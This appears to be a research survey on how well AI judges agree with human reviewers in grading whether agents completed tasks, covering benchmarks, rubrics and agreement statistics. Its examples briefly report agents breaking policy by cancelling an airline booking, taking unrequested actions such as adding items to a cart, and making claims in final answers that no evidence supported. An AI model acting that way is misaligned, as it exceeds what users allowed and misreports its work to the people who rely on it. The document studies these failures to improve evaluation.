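# Agreement between AI judges and human reviewers on whether an agent completed its task

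## Agent runs and the judges that grade them

An AI agent is an AI model that works toward a goal by taking a series of actions in software. It may click and type on a website, run commands on a computer, edit code, or change records in an airline's booking system. When it stops, somebody has to decide whether it did what the user asked. People can read through what the agent did, but agents produce far more work than people have time to read, so researchers and companies often give the job to a second AI model. Since 2024, a growing number of studies have measured how often that second model agrees with a human reviewer.

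An AI judge can misgrade even a simple shopping task. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent instructed to use a mock online shop to buy the cheapest cereal with a graphic character on the box. The agent added the right product, a 10.4-ounce box of Cocoa Puffs, to the cart, told the user that it had found the cereal, and stopped without paying. A second model, acting as judge, read the record of the attempt and counted it as a success. It reported that the agent had "successfully identified and purchased" the cereal, though the agent's closing message had not claimed a purchase.

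A *run* is the full record of one attempt: the instructions, the actions, the screens or other outputs, and whatever the agent wrote along the way. Papers also call it a trajectory, a transcript, a trace or an episode. Lù and colleagues treat a run as a chain of steps. Each step includes the state of the browser, the agent's reasoning about what to do next, and the action it then takes, which leads to a new state. The run ends with the final state of the page. The agent writes the reasoning itself, so the reasoning may not be true.

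Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. An agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Any grader has to determine the outcome, and graders differ considerably in the evidence they have.

### Three ways to grade a run

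A *rule-based grader* is a script, written for one task, that determines success without using a model. Its main advantage is that it can check the outcome directly. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on self-hosted websites, has scripts that check the address and state of the page and, where a task changes data, confirm that the order exists in the shop's records. A script that looked for an order would have failed the cereal run. The scripts of OSWorld, which tests control of a whole operating system, inspect files, application settings and databases. SWE-bench Verified gives agents real bug reports from Python projects and runs each project's tests. A fix passes only if it repairs the failing tests and breaks none of the others.

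But each new task needs its own script, and a script checks only what its author thought of. Lù and colleagues found a WebArena task that asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that named Acadia National Park in a full sentence failed because the script accepted only the name itself. Anthropic reports a grader that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Illusion of Progress?* that scripts for live websites can also break whenever the site changes its features or addresses.

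A human reviewer can look at the whole run and use judgment about what the user meant. He, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *WebVoyager*, gave their reviewers every screenshot and every action. Lù and colleagues also let theirs open the website itself when the screenshots were inconclusive. Researchers usually measure a judge against the reviewers' verdicts, which are called human labels. These labels take a lot of time to produce. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, spent roughly 800 hours of human work on a set of 1,019 runs, or about 47 minutes for each run they kept. A reviewer working from a recording also can't see anything the recording left out, such as a database entry that never appeared on screen.

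An *AI judge* is a model that reads a run, or only its result, and decides whether the agent completed the task. Papers also call it a verifier or a reward model. The basic version needs little more than a prompt. With one prompt in *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judges, the model receives the instruction and the run, and must be neutral, look for errors in the execution, give an explanation, and end with a verdict of true or false. The same prompt works for a new task without a new script, and a capable model easily recognizes a correct answer written as a full sentence.

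AI judges grade agent runs on different evidence, depending on what their designers supply. Pan, Zhang et al. (2024), in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, mostly supplied the last screenshot and the list of actions, because earlier screens had not helped the models of the time. He et al. supplied the last several screenshots and the agent's answer, but no list of actions. Xue et al. supplied the actions but left out the answer, because they had noticed that agents' final answers often contain invented claims. Rosset, Sharma et al. (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, included the answer, along with a written list of criteria and the most relevant screenshots for each one. A judge that receives only the end of a long run may never receive the screen on which the agent went wrong.

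Some newer judges inspect the machine after the agent has finished. In one case from *VeriCUA* (2026), the user had asked for one video and the agent recorded three clips. Two ordinary judges passed the run, but the *VeriCUA* judge found the extra clips in the device's media store and failed it. Inspection can also show that a run succeeded when ordinary judges failed it. In another case, the two ordinary judges failed an agent that had queued media in the requested order, which only the app's database could confirm. These checks are possible only while the machine still exists, so a judge grading an old recording has to rely on frames and logs.

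*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) shows how much the choice of grader matters by following one run through three graders. The run comes from tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. A customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation, and the agent does so even though the airline's policy forbids it. A script that compares the final database with the correct one fails the run. An AI judge reads the conversation, which ends smoothly and politely, and passes it. A simpler script, which checks only whether the task called for a change to the database and whether one took place, labels the run a premature commitment. Both scripts are right in this case, but they depend on an answer key. Im writes that a company serving real customers uses a judge that reads the transcript because it has no such key.

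### What people use the verdicts for

The simplest use of a judge is to report an agent's success rate. *WebVoyager* provided a set of tasks on live websites and a judge to grade them, and later work adopted the pair as a standard test. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) follows this protocol, in which a vision model receives the final 15 screenshots with the agent's text and returns success or failure. The paper had to use GPT-4o as the judge because the original, GPT-4V, had become obsolete. It also compared only agents scored under the same protocol, since the developers of some others had used human graders. Success rates reported under the same test name can therefore come from different graders.

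Developers also use judges' verdicts to choose training data for new models. Commonly, an agent attempts many tasks, a judge rejects the runs it grades as failures, and developers train a model to imitate the rest. Pan and colleagues did this for iPhone control, for which they had no existing training data. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes a similar filter for synthetic runs, in which a model checks whether the final screen satisfies the task description. Wrongly rejecting a run only wastes a good example, but wrongly passing one is worse because the new model learns to imitate a failure.

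In reinforcement learning, a model practices a task and receives a reward for doing well, and a judge's verdict can serve as that reward. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, observe that judges of phone agents are now used both to measure progress and to help produce it. Sun and colleagues estimate that a single training run may need millions of verdicts, which rules out human labels and, by their figures, the most expensive AI judges. Pan and colleagues tried a lighter method that needs no training, in which the agent reflected on any attempt the judge marked as a failure and then tried again.

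Companies also rely on judges when they choose between versions of an agent. A team may change the model, the prompt or the tools every few days, and a human study of each candidate would take too long. In the usual arrangement, which Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) describe in *GAUGE*, AI models play customers and talk to each version, a judge scores the conversations, and the higher-scoring version goes forward. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, states the underlying assumption that if the judge stays the same, a difference in judged success reflects a difference in real success. This assumption may not hold, because a new version may write or work differently from the old one, and the judge may then make different mistakes.

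### How researchers build a judge benchmark

None of these uses is safe without some evidence that the judge is right. Much of that evidence comes from *judge benchmarks*, which are sets of human-labeled runs that researchers build to test judges rather than agents.

The builders first collect runs from several agents, so that the judge is tested on different styles of work and a mix of successes and failures. Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 runs from four models on 351 web tasks, and Wang and colleagues collected 931 runs from four agents across 59 phone apps. Some builders reuse existing recordings. *CUARewardBench* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025) uses 272 desktop runs by seven agents, taken from a public archive of OSWorld attempts. It excludes tasks that no agent had solved, tasks that at least eight of its ten agent configurations had solved, and runs of 25 steps or more. This reduces the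 labeling work but limits the results to fairly short runs of medium difficulty.

Sun and colleagues object to reusing old recordings at all, because these can contain ambiguous instructions and technical faults that make it impossible to tell whether the judge or the data caused a mismatch. They set up their own machines, stocked them with files and accounts, drafted about 1,500 instructions and kept about 800. An automatic filter then removed runs ruined by a blocked website or network failure before any person reviewed them. This takes considerable effort, but it makes a failed run more likely to be the agent's own failure.

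Next, people label the runs. For AgentRewardBench, six experts judged whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it did anything unnecessary that could have side effects, and whether it kept repeating the same steps. For the phone runs, two to four graduate students graded each run independently, then discussed their disagreements. Sun and colleagues used three annotators per run and sent every split decision to two senior reviewers. The Youtu-Agent Team labeled its runs by hand, even though OSWorld provides grading scripts for the same tasks, because it wanted more reliable labels.

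The builders then withhold the labels from the judge. It is also good practice to hide the judge's verdicts from the human reviewers, since the verdicts might sway them. The annotators who audited 100 runs for *ANCHOR* didn't see the AI verifier's answers. Lù and colleagues also split their runs into 196 for development and 1,106 for testing. This kind of split lets designers adjust a prompt on one group and save the other for the final test.

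The last step is to compare the judge's verdicts with the reviewers'. A judge combines a model with a method, which is the choice of inputs and prompts, and a fair test has to separate their effects. Wang and colleagues ran six methods on each of five models. Sun and colleagues tried 27 models with one method, using the same prompt and, by default, the last five screenshots. Each run then falls into one of four groups: both the judge and the reviewers pass it, both fail it, only the judge passes it, or only the reviewers pass it. In the cereal run, only the judge gave a pass.

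### From side checks to separate studies

In 2024 researchers compared AI judges with human reviewers mostly in passing, inside papers about agents. He et al. had built a web agent and found that human grading did not scale. In January they proposed using GPT-4V instead, and checked its verdicts against human verdicts on the agent's runs. In April Pan et al. tested several judges on web and Android tasks. They compared the judges with human judgment on the Android tasks, but with the benchmark's own scripts on WebArena, so a judge that correctly disagreed with a faulty script would have been marked wrong.

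Studies dedicated to judges of agent runs began to appear in 2025. *AgentRewardBench* and a study by Xue and colleagues both came out in April. Xue and colleagues graded the runs of six web agents by hand, then used the labels to reassess the agents and to test a new judge. *CUARewardBench*, which covers desktop software, followed in October and has labels for individual steps as well as whole runs.

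The 2026 studies are broader and use more detailed human labels. In April Rosset and colleagues released runs with two separate human labels, one for how well the agent worked and one for whether the user got the result, since an agent can work correctly and still be blocked by a login wall. *AJ-Bench*, from the same month, tests judges that can inspect the environment. *OSReward*, from July, applies a single procedure to web, phone, Ubuntu and Windows runs. By September researchers had turned to comparisons between agents. Li examined 20 pairs of coding-agent versions, and Bodhwani and colleagues checked a judge's ranking of 25 agent configurations. In November Im returned to the human labels. Two annotators answered three questions about each of 120 customer-service runs: whether the agent had handled the task correctly, whether it had followed the policy, and whether it had been right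 to change the database or leave it alone.

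## How reviewers decide whether an agent succeeded, and why they disagree

Im asked annotators three questions about each customer-service run, and the answers can differ within a single run. For example, an agent may follow the airline's policy exactly but leave the customer's request unresolved. So before anyone compares an AI judge with human reviewers, someone has to decide which question the reviewers should answer and how strictly.

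### Choosing a standard of success

Rosset and colleagues collected two labels for each run, one for the outcome and one for the process. When a login wall stops an agent, the outcome is a failure, but the process gets full credit as long as the agent clearly reported the obstacle. Sun and colleagues base their main verdict on the outcome alone, so a login wall, a network failure or any other lasting obstacle makes the run a failure, however sensibly the agent behaved.

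A company needs outcome labels to measure how many customers got what they wanted. Developers deciding what to fix may learn more from process labels, because training an agent can't prevent failures caused by problems such as a website being down.

Even judging the outcome takes some interpretation. Rosset and colleagues ask whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. By that test, an agent that stops at the checkout page succeeds if the user never authorized a purchase and fails if the user did. An agent that asks for a missing detail instead of guessing also succeeds, even though it hasn't finished the errand.

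Judging an agent's process depends more on opinion than judging its outcome. Rosset and colleagues had pairs of outside annotators review the same web runs. On 103 tasks, the pairs agreed on the outcome 79.6% of the time but on the process only 72.8%. When the annotators instead scored the process on a scale and the researchers counted 80% or more as a pass, agreement fell to 68.9%. Users still care about the process. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let 1,058 people set tasks for two anonymous agents at a time and choose the better one. Correctness mattered most, but users also gave credit for useful partial progress and recovering from mistakes.

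Reviewers also need a rule for side effects that the user didn't request. One user wanted a comparison of shipping costs and delivery times for a coolant sensor at two shops, and the agent put the sensor in a cart. Rosset and colleagues treat such an extra as a failed outcome in almost every case. Sun and colleagues would pass the run if the agent also delivered the comparison. They would record the extra item in a separate alignment rating, which measures how closely the actions kept to what the user wanted. A run can pass even with their lowest alignment rating, which covers lasting harm such as deleting mail that the user only wanted to read. Of the 439 successful runs they rated, 59 contained a minor action outside the user's intent, which the pass-or-fail labels alone don't show.

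An agent can also give a correct answer that it never checked. Sun and colleagues fail such a run because they expect the agent to find or confirm its facts in the environment rather than rely on memory or a guess. Rosset and colleagues have a similar rule. In their example, an agent asked to name the highest-ranked hockey team in the NHL's Western Conference looks at only one of the conference's two divisions, so it can't know whether its answer is right, even if it happens to be.

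The two teams seem to disagree about whether smaller flaws should fail a run. Rosset and colleagues found that an early version of their judge failed runs over minor problems, such as an agent's unsupported remark that most Coursera courses are free to audit, so they instructed it to separate nitpicks from critical failures. Sun and colleagues require evidence for specific claims in an answer, so the same remark could fail a run under their rules. Rosset and colleagues also assume that users will accept a price of $5.95 rounded to $6. They give two harder cases: a user who asks for a table through Resy and gets it through OpenTable, and an answer about where the NeurIPS 2025 conference takes place that omits its secondary venue in Mexico City.

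A reviewer can judge code by whether a fix works or by whether the project's maintainers would accept it. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) contrasts the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified with the review that a real change goes through. The second standard is stricter and can include the code's style and placement. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe a bug in which a program uses an unset variable. Under their criteria, a patch must give the variable the right value, and must do so in a particular way and in a particular file. A patch that sets the variable elsewhere may pass the tests and still fail the review.

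Rosset and colleagues tested how much existing labels would change if a new reader applied different guidelines. They took 30 runs from AgentRewardBench that the original annotators had labeled successful and that the agent had ended by itself within its step limit. An expert reread them and rejected eight. The expert and the original annotators were both judging outcomes, so they didn't disagree because one judged outcome and the other process. Closer reading seems to explain part of the gap. In one of the eight runs, the agent had to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose a mattress listing with a phone screenshot, which is wrong under any guidelines. With only 30 runs, the true share of rejections could plausibly be anywhere between 14% and 44%. The sample also contained no runs labeled as failures, so the exercise could only lower the number of successes.

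### Google's experiment with 52 patches

Shi and colleagues at Google ran a more controlled test of how the written standard affects the labels. They used 52 patches that an automated repair system had generated for five bugs reported by Google's sanitizers, tools that catch faults such as misused memory. Every patch made the failing test pass, and the raters had to decide which were valid fixes.

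Three of the paper's authors served as raters. For each bug, each rater read the report and the reference fix, then wrote a *rubric*, a list of requirements that a valid fix must meet. Each rater labeled all 52 patches as valid or invalid twice, once under their own rubrics and once under a colleague's.

The team measured agreement among three raters with Fleiss's kappa, which compares how often raters give the same label with how often they would do so by chance. A value of 1 means they always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance. To compare two sets of labels, the team used Cohen's kappa, whose values have the same meaning.

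| Who labeled the 52 patches | Rubric | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Three original raters | Each used their own | 0.31 |
| Pairs of original raters | Each used their own | 0.19 to 0.39 |
| One original rater, twice | Their own and a colleague's | 0.35 to 0.49 |
| Pairs of original raters | Both used one rater's | 0.53 to 0.84 |
| Three new raters | All used a jointly written set | 0.66 |

When raters labeled the same patches again under a different rubric, their new labels matched their own earlier ones hardly better than they matched a colleague's. Remembering the patches should, if anything, have made a rater's two sets of labels more similar, so much of the disagreement came from the written requirements rather than the raters.

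Before the last step, the original raters reviewed their disagreements and designed a rubric template that covers the root cause of the bug, a checklist of requirements, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable fixes. They used it to write a rubric for each bug and gave the rubrics to three people who had not taken part in the study. These new raters reached 0.66.

The 52 patches covered only five bugs, an average of about ten per bug. Patches for the same bug tend to be similar, so one disputed requirement can split the raters on several patches at once, and the set has fewer than 52 independent cases. The last step also changed the raters as well as the rubrics. Still, the result was similar on a larger set of 115 patches for 48 bugs, where three raters with shared rubrics reached 0.60 on Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that uses 1 and 0 in the same way.

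### Where the disagreements come from

Shared rubrics reduced disagreement among Google's raters but did not eliminate it. On the larger set, all three raters gave the same label to 81 patches and disagreed on 34. Shi and colleagues found that in 15 of those 34 cases, raters had overlooked or failed to apply a requirement in the rubric. In nine, raters differed on whether to accept changes that went beyond the bug. The rubric was unclear in eight, and in the last two the raters disagreed about whether the code was correct.

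Oversight was the most common cause, and reviewers of web runs also tend to miss things. One of Rosset and colleagues' annotators described an agent that had to find the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 meeting several conditions. The annotator at first trusted the result because the agent had set the right filters, but a cheaper car was still visible in the listings. In another run, an agent said that some UPS locations offered services that no screen had shown, and the annotator gave credit because they sounded like normal UPS services. Reviewers are more likely to make this kind of mistake when a run looks orderly, and the evidence against the result may appear on only one of dozens of screens.

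Researchers have measured ambiguous instructions most thoroughly in coding tasks. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 Python developers screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, the larger set that SWE-bench Verified is drawn from. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how seriously the description left out necessary information and how seriously the tests might reject valid fixes. OpenAI kept the most severe of the three ratings. On that basis, 38.3% of tasks had a seriously incomplete description and 61.1% had seriously unfair tests.

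In one of these tasks, a user reports that a software library ignores a setting called "copy" and asks, "Is there anything I am missing?" It is unclear from the report whether the library should start applying the setting or remove it, so reviewers who had only the report could defend either fix. The hidden test, however, passes only if the library gives an exactly worded warning that the setting will be removed. OpenAI's developers were rating tasks, not agents' attempts, but anyone who later grades an attempt faces the same ambiguity.

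Reviewers apply more similar standards when judging whether a task is done than when judging how well or how safely the agent did it. For *Computer Agent Arena*, Wang and colleagues had three annotators relabel 100 runs. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.78 on whether the agent was correct, 0.72 on which agent they preferred, 0.70 on efficiency and 0.68 on safety. These differences are modest for a sample of this size, but they are consistent with the web annotators' trouble with process labels.

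The effect of lacking expertise is harder to isolate, because measuring it would require novices and experts to label the same runs. OpenAI's developers weren't necessarily experts in the projects they reviewed, but they had to pass a test built from 50 carefully labeled tasks and had time to study the code. Google's raters were experienced engineers but hadn't written the code they reviewed, and the team lists misunderstandings of the code among the causes of its first disagreements. Sun and colleagues had annotators use the applications before labeling any runs. Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written patches that had already been merged.

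Fatigue is the cause with the least evidence behind it. The annotators of *SWE-Cycle* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, averaged about one task an hour and worked no more than eight hours a day. That limit may help, but it doesn't show how much fatigue affects labels. Sun and colleagues had senior reviewers re-examine 373 candidates for a set of especially hard runs, and the reviewers found 18 wrong labels. Tired annotators could have made those errors, but so could annotators facing a confusing screen or an unfamiliar application. A benchmark team could measure the effect of fatigue directly by giving an annotator some runs twice without saying so, once early in a session and once late.

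### Whether a shared rubric finds the truth

Raters who share a rubric may agree because it leads them to the right answer, or because it leads them all to the same mistake. Some points may have no right answer until somebody chooses one. In Google's larger study, for example, an AI model drafted the rubrics and developers corrected them. In 31 of the 50 drafts, the developers cut superfluous constraints, such as a requirement that changes be minimal. The raters then disagreed about unnecessary changes in nine patches, and Shi and colleagues proposed a universal rule that any patch with unnecessary changes is invalid. Either that rule or its opposite would raise agreement if everyone applied it, so the increase alone wouldn't show which rule engineers should prefer.

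Rubrics can also contain factual errors. Nine of the 50 drafts did, for example by misidentifying the cause of the bug. If the developers had left these errors in, raters could have followed the rubrics correctly and still agreed on the wrong label.

Three reviewers with training and a shared rubric can still miss many flawed tasks, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI removed it if any of them reported a serious problem, so all three had passed each of the 500 tasks that remained. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed 138 of those tasks again, and another team rechecked each problem they reported. They found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In one task, the tests call a function by a name that isn't in the description, so a correct fix that uses another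 name fails.

OpenAI had picked those 138 tasks because its o3 model couldn't solve them consistently, and a group chosen that way would tend to include more broken tasks. The share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark is therefore probably lower. But the roughly 82 flawed tasks in this group alone make up 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) is similarly cautious about unanimous labels. Its dataset draws on the SWE-bench annotations and a comparable set for other programming languages, keeping only tasks on which all annotators agreed. The team then cleaned the data by hand once more to remove typical annotation errors.

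A shared rubric helps most when reviewers disagree because they apply different rules. It does little to help a reviewer who has overlooked the cheaper Porsche. To find out whether agreed labels are correct, researchers need a check from outside the original group, such as the database behind a booking site, a closer test of the patch, or a second team of reviewers.

### Collecting labels and settling disputes

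The number of reviewers depends partly on cost. According to *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, labeling a coding task costs about $100 and takes 1.05 hours. Using one reviewer is cheapest, but a single label doesn't show how much other reviewers might dispute it. Two reviewers can reveal a disagreement but not settle it, and Rosset and colleagues brought in a third when theirs were tied. Adding reviewers helps most when evidence is easy to miss. If each reviewer independently had an even chance of spotting a flaw, three would all miss it one time in eight, and six one time in 64. Real reviewers often miss the same things, so the actual gain is smaller.

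Someone then has to turn several opinions into one label. OpenAI's rule of keeping the most severe opinion removed 68.3% of the tasks it applied to, and OpenAI said this filtering was probably overzealous. The rule makes sense for choosing benchmark tasks, where the main harm from a mistake is losing a good task, but it would be a poor way to label runs because one reviewer's mistaken objection would turn a success into a failure.

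A majority vote is quick and keeps each opinion independent, but two reviewers who overlooked the cheaper Porsche would outvote the one who saw it. In a discussion, that reviewer can point to the listing. Google's raters settled their 34 disputes by discussion, which suits a set in which 15 splits came from reviewers missing something. Sun and colleagues' senior reviewers also discussed each disputed run instead of voting. However, a confident or senior person may sway the others in a discussion, and the final label doesn't show any doubts reviewers had. Benchmark builders can reduce these problems by recording every reviewer's first opinion and publishing it alongside the final label.

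Reviewers can work with or without seeing the AI judge's verdict. Showing it can help because the judge's explanation may lead a reviewer to evidence they had missed. *SWE-Cycle* had annotators decide whether the judge's verdicts were correct, using the bug report, the reference fix, the agent's patch and the logs. This is efficient, but a reviewer who starts from a fluent explanation may accept it too easily, which would raise the judge's measured agreement without making its verdicts more accurate. A second researcher checked 48 cases blind and found one discrepancy. This is reassuring, but a sample that small can't rule out an error rate as high as 11%.

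Collecting labels in two stages keeps the benefits of both methods. Rosset and colleagues took a blind label first and then showed annotators the judge's reasons. The annotators then changed about one outcome verdict in six, nearly always from success to failure. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes a similar process for auditing SWE-Bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark. Five engineers reviewed each suspect task and formed their own opinion before they saw an AI system's analysis. They marked 249 of the benchmark's 731 tasks as broken, compared with 200 for the AI-assisted review, so they evidently didn't just copy it. However, they saw only tasks that an automated filter had flagged, so the audit provides little evidence about flaws the filter missed.

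The builders must also decide whether to keep runs on which reviewers disagreed. One reason to remove them is that if the instruction supports two readings, a judge can disagree with the label without being wrong. Sun and colleagues discarded about a tenth of their annotated runs for quality problems instead of forcing a verdict. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* is much stricter and keeps only labels on which reviewers were unanimous. Its Python portion has description-clarity labels for 1,076 tasks and test labels for 833, compared with the 1,699 tasks that OpenAI's developers had annotated.

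Runs that divide human reviewers also tend to be hard for the AI judge, so removing them raises the judge's score without improving the judge. Using the same judge and rubrics throughout, Shi and colleagues reported a Cohen's kappa between the judge and the final human labels of 0.57 on all 115 patches and 0.75 on the 81 where reviewers were unanimous. Their counts imply that the judge matched the human label on 71 of the 81 unanimous patches (88%) but only 19 of the 34 disputed ones (56%), which is close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

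A company that uses this judge will still have to deal with disputed patches, and it won't know in advance which ones they are. The score on all patches is therefore a better guide to how the judge will perform in use than the score on unanimous patches, which measures how often the judge is wrong when people find the answer clear. A benchmark that publishes only the score on unanimous patches should at least report how many runs it removed.

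### Human agreement as a yardstick for judges

Researchers often compare a judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other, which shows how difficult the labeling is. A judge that matches reviewers 80% of the time looks weak if the reviewers match each other 95% of the time, but much better if they also match each other 80% of the time. Lù and colleagues report that their annotators agreed 89.3% of the time.

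A judge can score higher than the rate at which two reviewers agree, because researchers usually test a judge against a combined label, which can be more accurate than any one reviewer. Suppose that three reviewers are each right 85% of the time and that their mistakes are independent. Any two of them will agree on about 75% of runs, but the majority verdict of all three will be right on about 94%. A perfect judge would therefore match the majority on about 94% of runs. A judge only as accurate as one reviewer, with independent mistakes, would match it on about 81%, and so would appear to outperform the reviewers.

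In Google's results, the judge agreed with the raters' final labels less than individual raters did, scoring 0.57 against their average of 0.76. This is a fairer comparison than setting the judge's 0.57 beside the raters' agreement with each other, which was 0.60 on all 115 patches and makes the judge look about as reliable as a person. The raters' 0.76 is somewhat inflated, though, because each rater had helped to decide the final labels. A cleaner method would leave out one rater at a time, build the label from the others, and compare both the judge and the absent rater with that label.

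Reviewers can also agree because they make the same mistake. If every reviewer overlooks the same cheaper car, they agree perfectly, and a judge that notices it is marked wrong. Human agreement depends on how the researchers set up the labeling, too. On the same 52 patches from Google, agreement was 0.31 with one set of instructions and raters and 0.66 with another.

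## Calculating agreement between a judge and reviewers

Once each run has a single human label, the first step in measuring a judge is to count the runs that fall into each of the four combinations of judge and human verdicts. The common measures of agreement are all calculated from those four counts, but the same judge can look much better on one measure than on another.

Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) published the counts for two judges in *MM-ToolSandBox*. Their benchmark, built at Apple, tests agents that read images from a simulated user and act through software tools, for example by working out quantities from product photos and filling a shopping cart. To check their main judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, they drew 100 runs at random, 20 from each of five agent setups. Three experts labeled every run without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the majority decided each label.

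| | Judge passed | Judge failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers passed | 32 | 12 | 44 |
| Reviewers failed | 2 | 54 | 56 |
| Total | 34 | 66 | 100 |

The basic measures divide these counts in different ways.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, or raw agreement | (both pass + both fail) / all runs | 86 / 100 = 86% |
| Precision | both pass / all runs the judge passed | 32 / 34 = 94% |
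| Recall | both pass / all runs the reviewers passed | 32 / 44 = 73% |
| False-success rate | only the judge passes / all runs the reviewers failed | 2 / 56 = 4% |
| False-failure rate | only the reviewers pass / all runs the reviewers passed | 12 / 44 = 27% |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + share of failed runs the judge fails) / 2 | (73% + 96%) / 2 = 85% |

Precision and the false-success rate both depend on the two runs that only the judge passed, but they have different denominators. Precision is useful for deciding whether to believe a pass from the judge, and the false-success rate is useful for estimating how many failures the judge will pass.

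The 86% agreement figure doesn't show that this judge's mistakes are mostly in one direction. It almost never passes a failed run, but it rejects more than a quarter of the successful ones. That might be fine for a developer collecting training examples, but someone using the judge to report a success rate would get 34% instead of 44%.

Ma and colleagues tested three other models as judges on the same runs. Their published error rates give these counts:

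| Judge | Accuracy | False successes (of 56) | False failures (of 44) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 87% | 10 | 3 | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 86% | 2 | 12 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84% | 9 | 7 | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 2 | 18 | 78% |

Qwen and Claude differ by one point in accuracy, but Qwen passed 51 runs and Claude passed 34, so they disagreed on at least 17. The team preferred a judge that understates success, so it kept Claude as its default.

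*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends using balanced accuracy to choose between judges. In one of its examples, 8.3% of 1,000 responses broke a rule. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and correctly cleared 85% of the other responses, while judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%. B has higher accuracy, 90% to 85%, because most responses were clean and B cleared more of them. Balanced accuracy gives violations and clean responses equal weight, so A scores higher on it, 81% to 75%.

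They also object to F1, which combines precision and recall, because it ignores runs that both the judge and the reviewers mark as failures. F1 is 82% for the Claude judge, and it would still be 82% if there were 540 shared failures instead of 54. In their simulations, selecting by balanced accuracy found the judge that ranked models best in 75% of cases, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. The advantage could differ among realistic candidates, because the simulated judges' error rates were drawn uniformly from 0 to 100%, which made many of them far worse than any judge a team would consider. Balanced accuracy also gives successes and failures equal weight, and precision is more useful to a team that mainly wants to keep failures out of its training data.

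### Kappa and the base rate

Cohen's kappa, the chance-corrected measure that Google's team used to compare its raters, has this formula:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often the judge and the reviewers each pass runs. The Claude judge passed 34% of runs and the reviewers passed 44%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would pass 0.34 × 0.44, or 15%, of runs and both would fail 0.66 × 0.56, or 37%, so they would agree on 52%. They actually agreed on 86%, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.71, which means their agreement was about 71% of the way from chance to perfect.

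Ma and colleagues also used a judge to check whether the simulated user had behaved plausibly. One annotator labeled the same 100 runs for plausibility.

| | Judge passed | Judge failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator passed | 73 | 17 | 90 |
| Annotator failed | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 79 | 21 | 100 |

Raw agreement here is 77%, not much lower than 86%. But the judge and the reviewers both pass most runs, so unrelated verdicts would agree 0.90 × 0.79 + 0.10 × 0.21, or 73%, of the time. The judge's agreement is less than four points higher than that, so kappa is only 0.14. A judge that passed every run would reach 90% agreement but a kappa of zero.

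*Reliability without Validity* (2026) calls the gap between raw agreement and kappa "kappa deflation". The gap is 0.15 for the agent judge and 0.63 for the user judge.

The rarity of user failures, which Ma and colleagues give as the reason for the low kappa, explains only part of it. If the user judge kept the same error rates on a set with equal numbers of passes and failures, its kappa would rise only to 0.21, because it passes six of the ten failures. Ten failures are too few to tell how weak the judge is, since the true share of failures it passes could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83%.

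The base rate, the share of runs that truly succeeded, can still change kappa a great deal by itself. The next table holds the agent judge's error rates fixed and changes only the base rate.

| Runs that truly succeeded | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | 85% | 0.68 |
| 44% (the actual sample) | 86% | 85% | 0.71 |
| 90% | 75% | 85% | 0.33 |

Accuracy falls as successes become more common because this judge is wrong more often on successful runs than on failed ones. Kappa falls sharply at a 90% success rate because chance agreement has also risen to 63%. Precision also depends on the base rate, but balanced accuracy doesn't as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Those rates may change, since a set with few successes often has harder tasks.

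Statisticians have argued about this behavior of kappa for decades. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* attributes it either to an outcome that really is very common or to a rater who gives one verdict most of the time. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* argues, more fundamentally, that kappa calculates chance agreement as if raters always guess. Kappa therefore gives two careful reviewers little credit for agreeing when both pass 95% of runs because 95% succeeded.

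Some researchers therefore leave kappa out. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits it for deliberately skewed validation sets and reports raw agreement with two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. These treat chance agreement differently from kappa and stay high when one outcome dominates, which can also be a weakness. The user judge scores 0.54 on PABAK and 0.69 on AC1, but a judge that passed everything would score 0.80 and 0.89. Kappa is more useful as a warning for someone who needs to find the rare failures.

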